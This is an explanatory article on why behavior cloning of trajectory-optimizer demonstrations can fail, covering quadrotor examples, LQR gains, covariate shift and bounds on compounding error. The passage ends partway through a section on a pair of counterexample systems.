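# Why imitating locally optimal trajectories can fail: missing recovery data and compounding errors

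## Training a policy on the output of a trajectory optimizer

Imitation learning trains a controller from examples of good behavior. A person can provide the examples, but in robotics they often come from a trajectory optimizer, an algorithm that uses a mathematical model of a machine to compute a sequence of states and commands that scores well on a chosen objective. Engineers fit a neural network (the learner) to the output of the optimizer (the expert), then let the network control the machine. A well-known weakness of this method is that the learner constantly makes small mistakes, while the expert's trajectories show the task going well and may contain no examples of how to recover.

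### A quadrotor following a path

Take a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers, that has to fly a figure of eight. Its *state* at time step t, written x_t, is the set of numbers that describes its condition at that moment. Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC using Imitation*, use eight for this task: three for position, three for velocity and two for tilt. The *action* u_t has three numbers, the total thrust and the desired tilt in two directions, which a faster inner controller converts into commands for the propellers. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns one state into the next:

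x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + w_t

Here f is the model of the aircraft, and w_t stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as a gust of wind.

A *policy* π is a rule that maps the current state to an action, u = π(x). For path following, it also takes the next stretch of the desired path as an input. The *horizon* T is the number of steps for which the policy must act. The figure of eight in Tagliabue and How's simulations lasts seven seconds with ten decisions a second, so T is 70. The *cost* of each step is here a weighted sum of the squared distance from the desired state and the squared size of the action. This is the notation of control engineering, whereas reinforcement learning researchers often write s and a for state and action and maximize a reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed, as *Hybrid control trajectory optimization under uncertainty* (2017) points out.

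### What the optimizer solves

Given a starting state x_0, a trajectory optimizer looks for the actions that make the total cost as small as possible:

minimize ℓ(x_0, u_0) + ℓ(x_1, u_1) + … + ℓ(x_{T−1}, u_{T−1}) + φ(x_T)

subject to x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) at every step

The function ℓ is the cost of one step, and φ is the cost of the final state. The problem usually also includes limits, for example on thrust or on the airspace the quadrotor may enter. This standard form omits w_t, so the optimizer plans as if the model were exactly right.

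*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the optimal control problem as finding the best trajectory overall. Most practical solvers instead start from a guess and improve it step by step, using the slope and curvature of the cost around the current trajectory, until no small change helps. The result is *locally optimal*, but a very different trajectory may still be better. Obstacles are the standard cause of these local minima. Passing a pillar on the left and passing it on the right can each be one, and *Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026) notes that methods that rely on local information are liable to get stuck in the worse one.

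The starting guess therefore matters a good deal, though it can be crude. The method in *Communication-Constrained Energy-Optimal Trajectory Generation for Quadrotor UAVs in Urban Environments* (2026) begins with a straight line from start to goal, which the aircraft could not fly, and refines it. In *A Sequential Operator-Splitting Framework for Exploration of Nonconvex Trajectory Optimization Solution Spaces* (2025), a simulated vehicle had to get past several obstacles, and the same solver started separately from an arc to the left, a straight line and an arc to the right. Each guess led to a nearby solution, and only the straight line led to the one with the minimum cost.

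Local optimality causes a separate problem for imitation. Two demonstrations that start from nearly the same state may pass an obstacle on different sides, which gives the policy conflicting examples. But recovery data would be missing even from a single globally optimal trajectory.

### How iterative LQR finds a trajectory

One family of solvers deserves a closer look, because it produces feedback along with the trajectory. Its building block is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which solves the problem exactly when the dynamics are linear, x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, and the cost is quadratic, with a matrix Q weighting the state and R the action. As Gammelli and colleagues set out, the best action is then proportional to the state, u = −K_t x, and the gain matrix K_t comes from a calculation that runs backward from the final step:

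K_t = (R + BᵀP_{t+1}B)⁻¹ BᵀP_{t+1}A

The matrix P_{t+1} summarizes the cost remaining after the current step. For example, suppose x is the quadrotor's sideways offset from its path and each action shifts it directly, so that x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t. If the cost weights offset and action equally, then over a long horizon P settles at about 1.62 and the gain at about 0.62. Each step removes roughly 62% of the offset, so an offset of one meter shrinks to 38 centimeters and then to 15.

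A real quadrotor is not linear. Differential dynamic programming, which according to *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Perspective on Optimal Control* (2026) dates from the 1960s, and its later and simpler relative *iterative LQR* handle this by working around a current best trajectory, the nominal one. *Pareto-Optimal Entropy-Regularized Trajectory Optimization* (2026) lays out the loop. It rests on the value function V_t(x), the lowest cost obtainable from state x at step t onward, which obeys Bellman's recursion:

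V_t(x) = min over u of [ ℓ(x, u) + V_{t+1}(f(x, u)) ]

A backward pass starts at the last step and approximates V_t by a quadratic function near the nominal trajectory. Each step yields an adjustment k_t to the planned action and a gain K_t for deviations from the planned state. A forward pass then simulates the system under u = u_t + k_t + K_t(x − x_t), where x_t and u_t are the nominal state and action and x is the state reached in the simulation. K_t now includes the regulator's minus sign. If the solver accepts the new trajectory, it becomes the nominal one, and the two passes repeat. The main difference within this family of methods is that differential dynamic programming uses second-order expansions of both the dynamics and the cost, while iterative LQR uses a linear approximation of the dynamics.

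At convergence the adjustments k_t vanish, and what remains is a planned trajectory plus a rule for small departures from it.

### Three kinds of output

What an engineer can do about missing recovery data depends heavily on the form in which the optimizer delivers its answer.

The least informative form is a sequence of actions alone. Gammelli and colleagues call this *open loop* because each action depends only on the starting state and the time. If a gust pushes the quadrotor half a meter to the left at step 40, the thrust and tilt commanded at step 41 stay the same. Engineers accept this because an open-loop sequence is quicker to compute than a full policy, and they can add robustness afterward with a separate tracking controller or by optimizing again.

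Iterative LQR delivers more, namely the sequence together with its gains:

u = u_t + K_t(x − x_t)

This is *closed loop*, since the action depends on the current state. If the relevant entry of K_t is five degrees of tilt per meter of sideways offset, a quadrotor 20 centimeters to the side of its planned position gets one degree of corrective tilt on top of the planned command. The formula takes very little compute to evaluate, and it supplies an action for states that the planned trajectory never visits. However, it is only valid near that trajectory, because the solver derived the gains from approximations around it. Ten meters away, the formula may give a useless command. Limits on the actions weaken it further. *Hybrid control trajectory optimization under uncertainty* describes a version of differential dynamic programming with hard limits, in which the solver sets the gains to zero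 for any control at its limit. A maneuver flown at full thrust would then have no thrust correction.

*Model predictive control* (MPC) solves a short trajectory optimization from the current state at every step, executes only the first action, and discards the rest of the plan. Tagliabue and How's path-following expert plans 30 steps, or three seconds, ahead. MPC defines a policy because it returns an action for whatever state it starts from, unless the optimization has no solution there, as can happen when the reference changes too abruptly. The policy has no explicit formula and exists only as an optimization problem. An engineer can put the simulated quadrotor half a meter off the path, tilted the wrong way, and compute an action for that state, though the action is only as good as the model. MPC can therefore supply recovery data, which a stored action sequence cannot, but someone has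 to run it from the states where recovery is needed, because a recording of an undisturbed figure of eight contains only the states of that flight.

### Why replace the optimizer with a network

MPC is already a policy, and the main reason to train a second one to copy it is speed. A robot's body and surroundings keep changing while its computer works, so a well-chosen target can be out of date before the robot executes it (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*). In the quadrotor that Gammelli and colleagues use as an example, typical rates are about 10 cycles a second for the trajectory planner and about 200 for the low-level flight controller.

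A small network removes most of the delay. Tagliabue and How trained one with 14 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units to make a quadrotor do a 360-degree flip. It takes 15 microseconds on average to compute an action on the aircraft's own processor. Earlier work had reported 2.7 milliseconds for a nonlinear MPC on the same kind of computer, which is 180 times as long. For path following, their network took 0.03 milliseconds and the optimizer took 8.4. The optimizer could compute at most 100 actions a second using the whole processor, while the network ran at 500. The network's speed advantage grows with the planning horizon, because a longer plan makes the optimization problem bigger but hardly changes the network's workload.

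The other common reason to train a policy is that a network can take camera images as input. An optimizer of the kind described here needs numerical values for the state, but a quadrotor's exact position and velocity are not available outside a laboratory. They are available during training in simulation, so the optimizer can compute the action from the state while the network learns to produce that action from the corresponding image. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) argues for such end-to-end learning in general because it is notoriously difficult to design by hand both the extraction of features from rich sensor data and the mapping from those features to commands. Tagliabue and How's networks act on an estimate of the state instead of an image, so their results are relevant only to the argument from speed.

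### Behavior cloning and its two errors

The simplest way to train the network is *behavior cloning*, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The engineer runs the expert, records pairs of states and actions (x_i, u_i), and adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average squared difference between its actions and the expert's as small as possible:

minimize over θ (1/n) Σ ‖π_θ(x_i) − u_i‖²

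This objective does not refer to time. It treats the 70 steps of a figure of eight as 70 separate prediction problems with known answers, so an error on one does not affect the next.

In flight, each action moves the quadrotor, and the resulting state is the policy's next input. A slightly wrong tilt at step 10 leads to a slightly different state at step 11, perhaps one that no demonstration contains. This is *covariate shift*, in which the inputs during use follow a different distribution from those in the training data, even though the right action for any given state has not changed. Tagliabue and How list three causes: a mismatch between the simulator and the real aircraft, disturbances that were absent during training, and the learner's own errors. The last is always present to some degree, because no network fits its data perfectly.

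Behavior cloning minimizes *on-expert error*, the learner's action error on states that the demonstrations visit. Engineers estimate it by computing the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations. The user of the quadrotor cares about *execution error*, which is how far the learner's own run departs from the expert's, either in the path flown or in the cost incurred. Tagliabue and How report a version of it as the "expert gap", the difference between the learner's cost and the expert's, divided by the expert's cost.

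A policy can succeed in the conditions of its demonstrations and still fail when it is disturbed. In one of Tagliabue and How's simulated comparisons, several methods learned to fly a figure of eight from undisturbed demonstrations, and a flight counted as successful if the quadrotor never broke a limit on its state. In still air, every method had a 100% success rate, including plain behavior cloning. In a wind with a force of 25 to 30% of the aircraft's weight, behavior cloning's success rate was zero, even after 20 to 30 demonstrations, although a change in the aircraft's drag left it at 100%. Success in this wind was possible, since networks trained on the same expert with additional examples computed from the expert's own solution succeeded in practically every flight.

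Even in calm air, a learned policy that makes a small error at every step creates its own disturbance. The disturbance term w_t in the dynamics covers wind, but Tagliabue and How also explicitly count the policy's approximation errors among its sources. Whether these errors die out or accumulate depends on the aircraft and on the actions the policy chooses once it is off the path. Held-out demonstrations test neither, because they come from the same expert flying in the same conditions, so a policy can score almost perfectly on them and still crash.

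## What an optimal trajectory does not show

Neither the training data nor the held-out demonstrations show how the expert would act in states it never visited. Near the path, one matrix per time step captures most of this missing information.

### Recovery as a derivative

Suppose the expert passes through the state x_t, and a small deviation δ puts the system at x_t + δ instead. *Recovery* is the expert's response to that deviation, meaning the difference between its action at x_t + δ and its action at x_t. If the policy is smooth and the deviation small, the response is close to linear:

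π*(x_t + δ) − π*(x_t) ≈ K_t δ

Here π* is the expert's policy, and K_t is its derivative with respect to the state, evaluated at x_t. If the expert uses the feedback rule from iterative LQR, K_t is the solver's gain matrix.

Whether the response brings the system back depends on the dynamics as well. Let A_t and B_t be the slopes of the dynamics f at that point of the path, with respect to the state and the action. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use these slopes to follow a small deviation from one step to the next. For a learner whose action on the path is off by e_t, and whose own derivative there is K̂_t, the same calculation gives

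δ_{t+1} ≈ (A_t + B_t K̂_t) δ_t + B_t e_t

On-expert error measures e_t but not K̂_t, which acts on the deviation at every step. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) derives the continuous-time version around each state in a dataset. In that version, small deviations die out if every eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix has a negative real part. That matrix contains the gradient of the learned policy, and the standard behavior cloning loss has no term for this gradient.

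A recorded trajectory contains some information about K_t, since both the states and the actions change along it. But a single flight of the quadrotor is a curve through an eight-dimensional state space, so at any point the recorded states vary only in the direction of travel, not in the seven directions across it. Adding a term to the policy that is zero on the curve would leave the fit to the data unchanged, however steeply that term rises on either side.

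Those seven directions do not all matter equally. Zhang and colleagues point out that the learner's errors affect the state only through its actions, so the deviations that matter are mainly those a wrong action can cause. They measure these with the controllability Gramian, a matrix that adds up how far small random disturbances of the action would have pushed the state by a given step. Disturbances push the state far in directions where the Gramian is large, but barely reach it or soon fade where the Gramian is small. The learner therefore needs the expert's response mostly in the directions where errors compound fastest, and Zhang and colleagues note that an undisturbed, optimal run may never move in those directions.

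### A one-dimensional example

Let the state be a single number x, the sideways offset from a straight path, and let the dynamics be

x' = 1.1x + u

where x' is the next offset. Left alone, an offset grows by 10% per step. The expert uses u = −0.6x, so that x' = 0.5x and the offset halves each time. This is also the optimal policy, over a long horizon, for a cost of 0.54x² + u² per step.

Start the expert exactly on the path, at x = 0, and let it run for 50 steps. It records the pair (0, 0) fifty times. Now fit a linear policy u = kx to the recording. Every value of the gain k fits perfectly, since k times zero is zero, and yet the resulting controllers differ enormously:

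| Learner's gain k | On-expert error | Growth factor per step | A 1 cm offset after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | practically zero |
| −0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 cm |
| −0.05 | 0 | 1.05 | 11 cm |
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.17 m |
| +0.1 | 0 | 1.2 | 91 m |

Training on this dataset naturally produces the learner with gain 0, because a network can fit targets that are all 0 by always outputting 0. This learner multiplies an offset by about 117 over the run. More data of the same kind would not help, because every gain fits even a million copies of (0, 0).

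Starting the same expert at x = 1 solves the problem. The state-action pairs are then (1, −0.6), (0.5, −0.3), (0.25, −0.15) and so on, and the first pair alone determines the gain, −0.6. The demonstration doesn't need to include noise or failure. But this works because the learner is linear and the correct gain is the same at every offset and every step.

*TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a sufficient condition on how closely the learner matches the expert off the path. It applies to experts whose closed loop is incrementally stable, meaning that two runs which start apart or receive slightly different inputs draw together again. For a chosen tolerance ε, the states within ε of the expert's path form a tube. If the learner's action differs from the expert's by little enough everywhere in the tube, the learner's run never leaves it. The permitted difference depends on how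 strongly the expert's closed loop reacts to disturbed actions. In the example, a persistent action error of size s moves the expert by at most 2s, so the permitted difference is ε/2. At the edge of the tube, a learner with gain 0 differs from the expert by 0.6ε, which is more than the condition permits. Any gain from −1.1 to −0.1 meets the condition.

The learner can be wrong about the gain by 0.5 in either direction and still stay within the tolerance, but the demonstration from x = 0 does not determine the gain even to that precision.

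### The argument in four premises

The example is a small case of a general argument:

1. The demonstrations cover a thin set of states.
2. The learner makes at least small errors on that set.
3. Fitting the demonstrations does not fix what the learner does off the set.
4. What it does there decides whether deviations shrink or grow.

A learner can therefore fit the demonstrations almost perfectly and still drift far from the path. It need not drift, because a gain of −0.6 also fits the data and the learner may arrive at it by luck.

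The argument depends on the learner making errors, an assumption that is hard to dispute. A learner with gain 0 that starts exactly at x = 0 and always outputs 0 stays on the path forever. If its output is instead wrong by one millimeter per step, always to the same side, it is 1.16 meters off the path after 50 steps. With the expert's gain, the same mistake would leave the system two millimeters off. Outside a simulator, gusts would push even a learner with a perfect fit off the path.

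The other three premises each face a serious objection.

### Varied starting states

Starting the expert from many different states can be enough to fix thin coverage, as the demonstration from x = 1 shows, and engineers almost always vary the start in practice. It is still unclear how much of the state space the resulting trajectories cover, and for how long.

A stabilizing expert removes the variation quickly. In the example, offsets that start between −1 and 1 are within 0.001 of the path after ten steps. This hardly matters for a linear policy with one fixed gain, because the response learned at step 1 is also correct at step 40. It matters a good deal on a figure of eight, because the aircraft's speed and tilt at step 40 differ from those at the start, and so does the right response to an offset. By then the demonstrations have converged on nearly the same states, so they contain little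 information about that response.

*Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design* (2022) describes this pattern in networks trained on open-loop optimal solutions from multiple sampled starting points. The training data for time t contain the states the optimal controller would reach by then, but the learned controller reaches different states. The gap between the learned and optimal actions grows sharply at late times.

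Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, tested such networks on a Burgers'-type equation, a high-dimensional nonlinear system that is unstable without control. They found that a surprisingly large fraction of the networks failed to stabilize it despite good accuracy on test data. In one simulation, the network-controlled system followed the optimal trajectory closely until about time 15 and then became unstable. Missing recovery data may not fully explain these failures, since a fitted network can also output a slightly wrong action at the target state, so that the system no longer rests there. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) concludes that low error on trajectories from independently drawn starting states is not enough to judge a controller, and recommends closed-loop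 tests of stability and performance.

Using many trajectories can partly compensate for thin coverage. *Accelerating trajectory optimization with Sobolev-trained diffusion policies* (Le Hellard, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier method DiffuSolve used about 200,000 locally optimal trajectories for one quadrotor navigation task, and that computing them took 20 hours on 200 processor cores. Varying the starting states therefore improves coverage but still leaves gaps, and it requires much more computation as the number of state variables grows.

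### Networks that extrapolate well

Another objection is that, although the data don't determine behavior off the path, this does no harm. Of the functions that fit the data, neural networks tend to learn smooth ones, and a smooth continuation of good behavior might also be good.

Imitating optimal trajectories is sometimes enough. Tagliabue and How's cloned quadrotor policy coped with a change in drag. Pfrommer and colleagues report a clearer case, a simulated swimmer whose expert was very robust because the task is simple. Plain behavior cloning came close to the expert's performance with every number of demonstrations they tried.

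Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that matching actions on the path is enough if the learner and the expert are both free of abrupt changes and the expert's closed loop reacts to small disturbances less than proportionally, so that halving a small disturbance more than halves its effect. This last condition is demanding, and ordinary linear feedback does not meet it. In the one-dimensional example, halving the disturbance exactly halves the effect, so the guarantee also requires the learner to match the expert's first derivative. They tested the theory on an artificial ten-dimensional system in which they could set how the effect scales with the disturbance. As predicted, learners trained only to match actions became markedly worse at around the point where the scaling becomes proportional. Learners that also matched derivatives continued to perform well with less robust experts.

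Smoothness alone does not determine whether errors compound. The learner with gain 0 is as smooth as a function can be, and whether it does harm depends on the dynamics. If the offset shrank by 10% per step without any control, a gain of 0 would do no harm. But a gain of +0.2 would also fit the single pair (0, 0), and it would make offsets in that same system grow by 10% per step. Formal results show that large compounding errors can occur even when the system settles by itself.

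The objection therefore holds for error-tolerant systems with robust experts. In an unstable system, the network would extrapolate safely only if it happened to produce a stabilizing response that no example contained.

### Optimizers that also supply gains

Methods such as iterative LQR return feedback gains K_t along with the trajectory, so the recovery information is available to the engineer. Behavior cloning discards it because it fits only state-action pairs, which don't include the derivative of the action with respect to the state. The claim that recovery information is missing therefore applies to the dataset, not to everything the optimizer could provide.

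An engineer can therefore test the effect of the gains by training the same network on the same kind of trajectories with and without them. Le Hellard and colleagues did this with diffusion policies, networks that generate a stretch of future states or actions by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They trained one version only to imitate the solver's trajectories and another with *Sobolev training*, in which the loss also penalizes differences between the network's derivatives and those that follow from the solver's gains.

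On most tasks, the version without gains needed five to ten times as many trajectories to match the version with gains. On a torque-controlled inverted pendulum, the version with gains succeeded after three trajectories, while the other never succeeded. In the quadrotor flights with 50 training trajectories and no obstacles, the policy without gains got worse whenever it began to deviate from a straight line. With an obstacle in the way, it could not recover once it had come too close. Le Hellard and colleagues suggest that this is because optimal paths pass close to obstacles without touching them, so the data contain no examples of contact. The version with gains corrected itself smoothly.

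The comparison supports the idea that the missing derivative causes much of the trouble, but it does not isolate that cause. Fitting derivatives also reduces overfitting, which would help a network trained on a few dozen trajectories even if recovery played no role. Adding gains was also not enough for every learner. A plain network trained with them on the easiest robot-arm task succeeded only with 8 to 16 trajectories and a particular length of training, and overfitted otherwise.

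The pairs also omit the model of the dynamics. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) stresses that its negative results depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics. A learner that knew them could in principle consider only policies that stabilize the system. In the one-dimensional example, anyone who knows that x' = 1.1x + u can rule out a gain of 0 without seeing a recovery, although many acceptable gains would remain. An engineer who has run a trajectory optimizer already has such a model, so the gap in the data is often avoidable, but plain behavior cloning does not use the model.

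### Optimality and coverage

These failures come from demonstrations that cover too narrow a range of states, and optimality is only one cause of narrow coverage. Le Hellard and colleagues correctly observe that locally optimal trajectories contain no small missteps and that this may worsen compounding errors, but they come close to blaming optimality itself.

A worse expert for the same example, u = −0.2x, removes only a tenth of the offset per step. Starting from an offset of 1, its total cost is about 3.05, compared with 1.2 for the optimal policy. If it starts at x = 0, the recording contains the same useless pair (0, 0), and a learner trained on it has the same problem. ALVINN, a road-following network of the late 1980s, learned from human driving. That driving was not the output of an optimizer either, and it also contained few examples of returning to the lane.

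Conversely, an optimal expert causes no such problem if its demonstrations are broad enough. Demonstrations of the optimal policy u = −0.6x from a range of offsets determine the gain completely. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a more general result for a smooth expert that stabilizes the system, with demonstrations that are spread out in every direction of the state space at every step after the first. Under these conditions, plain behavior cloning avoids exponential growth of errors. Its execution error exceeds its on-expert error by a factor that grows only in proportion to the horizon, plus a small term for states near the edge of the covered region. This holds even if the system is unstable without control, and the expert does not have to be suboptimal or make mistakes.

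Its coverage condition is strong, though, and a noise-free optimizer will rarely meet it, partly because its trajectories are optimal. An optimizer that plans on an exact model has no disturbances to correct, and it does not leave the path by accident, since doing so usually worsens the objective. A less skilled demonstrator covers some off-path states through its errors.

### Why a strong stabilizer shows little recovery

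A good expert can also be uninformative because it corrects deviations so fast. Compare three experts for x' = 1.1x + u, each released at x = 1 and recorded for 50 steps:

- With u = −1.1x, the offset is gone after one step. The recording contains one informative pair and 49 copies of (0, 0).
- With u = −0.6x, the offset stays above one hundredth of its starting value for seven pairs.
- With u = −0.15x, the offset shrinks by only 5% per step, and all 50 pairs show the expert correcting a visible deviation.

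With perfect data and a linear learner, one informative pair would be enough to determine the gain. Real training minimizes an average over all the pairs and stops at some small error, so how accurately it learns the gain depends on how much a wrong gain adds to that average. The same error in the gain adds nearly eight times as much to the loss on the slowest expert's recording as on the recording of the expert that halves the offset. The better stabilizer therefore provides a weaker training signal about its gain.

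A strongly stabilizing expert can make imitation easier or harder. If the learner already responds roughly as the expert does, a strongly stabilizing loop keeps the effects of its remaining errors small, which fits the finding of Pfrommer and colleagues that more robust experts are easier to imitate. But a recording of such an expert contains few examples from which to learn that response. Which effect dominates will depend on the system and on how the network extrapolates.

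One way around this is to obtain the expert's response to deviations without waiting for them to occur. Pfrommer and colleagues add the expert's derivatives to the training loss and show that estimates from small finite differences can replace exact derivatives. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the same loss to limit the shift in states that the learned policy causes. For an MPC expert, computing finite differences means solving the optimization again from slightly different states.

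### Two meanings of "local"

Descriptions of this problem often attribute it to "locally optimal" trajectories, and the word "local" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse.

A locally optimal trajectory can be a *local optimum*, such as a route around the worse side of a pillar. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues face this issue because they generate their data with Pontryagin's minimum principle, a set of equations that every optimal trajectory has to satisfy. Suboptimal trajectories can satisfy them too, so for most systems a solution isn't guaranteed to be optimal. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues assume that theirs are.

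The other is *local validity*. The gains from iterative LQR, for example, are valid only near one path. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues describe the same limit for an LQR controller designed around a resting point, which is close to optimal near that point but may fail to stabilize the system when it starts far away.

Neither meaning implies the other. The best route around the pillar still comes with gains that are valid only near that route. An MPC controller with an imperfect solver can choose a route on the worse side of the pillar but still compute an action from almost any state. The one-dimensional example is local in neither sense, because its cost has a single optimum and its feedback rule is exact at every offset. Its demonstration from x = 0 still doesn't include any recovery.

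Local optima become a greater concern when an engineer queries the solver again for the correct action at new states, because it can return actions from different routes for two neighboring states. Since their solver may not find the global optimum, Le Hellard and colleagues run it twice at each new starting state, once from a simple interpolated guess and once from the learner's own trajectory, and keep the result with the lower objective value.

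## How small errors grow over time

The harm from missing recovery data depends on how long the policy has to act, and an error rate that looks negligible per step can still ruin a long run. In theoretical results, the growth of execution error with the horizon T ranges from none to exponential. The growth rate depends mostly on whether the actions are discrete or continuous, and on whether deviations die out while the learner is in control.

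### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors in behavior cloning compound, and derived a bound that grows with the square of the horizon. The argument is easiest to follow for a task with a few distinct actions, such as steering left, straight or right, where the learner either picks the expert's action or makes a mistake.

Suppose that on the states the expert visits, the learner makes a mistake with probability e per step, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in exactly the states where the expert would be, so the rate e applies. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most eT. After a mistake, the learner may be in a state that no demonstration contains, and nothing limits its error rate there. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at every step, or T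 in total. The expected extra cost is then at most

eT × T = eT²

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance of a mistake is at most 10%, the damage is at most 100, and the bound is 10. If each mistake cost 1 and had no effect on later steps, the expected cost would be only eT, or 0.1. (The bound of 10 is a little generous, because a mistake late in the run leaves fewer steps to pay for. Adding up the remaining steps gives 5.05, which still grows with the square of T.)

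Errors can grow this fast in a simple example where a car drives on a road beside a ditch. Driving on the road carries no penalty, a wrong turn puts the car in the ditch, and each step there adds a penalty of 1. The expert could drive out in one step, but it never enters the ditch, so the learner doesn't know how to get out and stays there. With the same numbers, this learner accumulates an average penalty of 4.9, compared with about 0.1 for a learner that made just as many mistakes but knew the way out. Almost all of the penalty therefore comes from the missing recovery, which is why DAgger, a method that asks the expert to label the states the learner reaches, has a bound that is only linear in T for tasks like this.

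### How the log loss can remove the horizon

The quadratic bound makes it look as if learning from recorded demonstrations were fundamentally harder than ordinary supervised learning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is not always so. In their version of behavior cloning, the learner gives a probability π(u | x) to each possible action, and training minimizes the *log loss*, summed over all recorded state-action pairs:

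minimize Σ log( 1 / π(u_i | x_i) )

The loss becomes very large if the learner gives a low probability to an action that the expert took. Training with this loss is already common practice, including for language models.

The improvement comes from counting mistakes per run instead of per step. If the expert and the learner start in the same state and face the same random outcomes in the environment, they pass through identical states until they first disagree. The probability that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so we can estimate it on the expert's states alone, without knowing how the learner acts elsewhere. In a run with a disagreement, the learner's extra cost is at most R, the largest possible total cost of a run, so the expected extra cost is at most R times the probability of a disagreement.

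The classical argument bounds that probability by multiplying the error per step by T. The log loss controls it directly, because the sum of the log terms along a trajectory is, apart from a part that the policy does not affect, the log of one over the probability of the whole trajectory. Suppose there are n demonstrations from a deterministic expert, and the learner chooses from a finite set of |Π| candidate policies that includes the expert's. With a probability of at least 95%, the extra cost is then at most

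8R · log(40|Π|) / n

The horizon T does not appear in this formula. If a run either succeeds or fails, so that R = 1, the bound does not depend on the run's length. If each step can add 1 to the total loss, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T.

The new result is consistent with the ditch example, where a learner with an error rate of 0.001 still loses 4.9, because it concerns how many demonstrations the learner needs to make mistakes that rare. The result also depends on using one policy, with the same parameters, at every step. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with T, and the quadratic growth returns when every step can add 1 to the loss. Randomness in the expert also weakens the result, because the bound then generally falls only as 1/√n. With R = T, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with T² again.

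Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning experts trained by reinforcement learning, one controlling a simulated walking robot and one playing an Atari game. They varied the horizon and scaled the rewards to make the results comparable. The learner's shortfall did not grow with the horizon in either task, and in the game it shrank slightly.

### Why continuous actions are different

Both bounds depend on how often the learner's action differs from the expert's, and with continuous actions the two almost always differ. If the quadrotor's expert commands a tilt of 3.2 degrees and the network outputs 3.2001, that counts as a disagreement, although the difference is harmless in itself.

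Simchowitz and colleagues prove that more data does not solve this. They consider a learner that must reproduce an unknown function on an interval, given n exact samples and a limit on how steep the function can be. Its average error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, but in the worst case the probability that its output at a new point is not exactly right is 1 for every n. With e = 1, the quadratic bound is T², which is useless because the total loss of a run can never exceed T. The log-loss result fails in the same way because it relies on the learner's distribution over trajectories getting close to the expert's. For a deterministic expert with continuous actions, the distance between the two distributions can stay at its maximum however accurate the learner is.

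Rounding the actions to a grid would make exact matches possible again, but every action would then contain a small rounding error, which could also grow over the run.

The walking robot also has continuous actions, and its results did not get worse as the horizon grew, so compounding is not inevitable in continuous control. The theorem can explain this result only if the expert's actions were random enough for a learner to match their distribution. For a deterministic expert, such as a trajectory optimizer, a useful bound has to account for the size of each error and whether the system then amplifies or dampens it.

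### The error recursion

For small deviations, the recursion given earlier does both. If the learner is δ_t away from the expert's state, its action differs from the expert's by e_t + K̂δ_t, where e_t is now its action error on the path and no longer a probability, and K̂ is its gain. With A and B as the slopes of the dynamics with respect to state and action, the next deviation is

δ_{t+1} = (A + BK̂)δ_t + Be_t

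A, B and K̂ generally vary along the path, but treating them as constant shows what matters. Each error enters once, through B, and the matrix A + BK̂ then multiplies it at every later step. In a single direction, that matrix is just a growth factor g. If the learner's action errors push the system s to the same side at every step, the deviation after T steps is

s(1 + g + g² + … + g^{T−1})

For g between 0 and 1, this never exceeds s/(1 − g), however long the run. At g = 1, the errors add up to sT. If the cost is the distance from the path, the total cost is then about sT²/2. Quadratic growth is therefore the borderline case between stability and instability here. For g above 1, the errors grow exponentially.

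When deviations grow exponentially, making a learner more accurate only briefly delays large deviations. If deviations grow by 10% per step, a learner that starts with errors ten times smaller reaches the same deviation only 24 steps later. Making the errors a thousand times smaller delays it by about 72 steps, roughly the number the quadrotor in the simulations described earlier takes to fly one figure of eight.

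### Stability of the expert and stability of the learner

The recursion is only accurate for small deviations. A more general way to say that errors die out is *exponential incremental stability*. A system has this property if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that any two runs, with states x and x′ and inputs u and u′, satisfy

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ_{k≤t} Cρ^{t−k} ‖u_k − u′_k‖

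The initial difference and the effect of every later difference in the inputs fade by a factor ρ per step. The constant C allows a difference to grow for a while before it fades. The inputs are the actions if the system has no controller, or disturbances added to the policy's actions if the system is under a policy. For the one-dimensional expert that halves its offset at every step, C = 1 and ρ = 0.5.

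If the system is stable in this sense under the *learner*, errors do not compound. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the execution error is then at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × on-expert error

where L limits how steep the learner's policy is, and the on-expert error is a sum over the steps. For a learner with exactly the one-dimensional expert's gain of −0.6, the factor is 5.2 for a run of any length.

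But engineers usually have evidence that the system is stable under the expert's control, which does not imply that it is stable under the learner's. A learned policy can match the expert in the demonstrated states but act differently in other states, where the same system may then behave quite differently.

Small errors can grow even in a system that settles by itself, where one might expect them to fade without correction from the learner. Simchowitz and colleagues showed this by constructing a pair of systems.

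### The challenging pair

Each system has two state variables, p and q, and two actions, u_p and u_q, which are added directly to the next state. The construction has an adjustable parameter μ, and with μ = 1/4 the two systems and their experts are:

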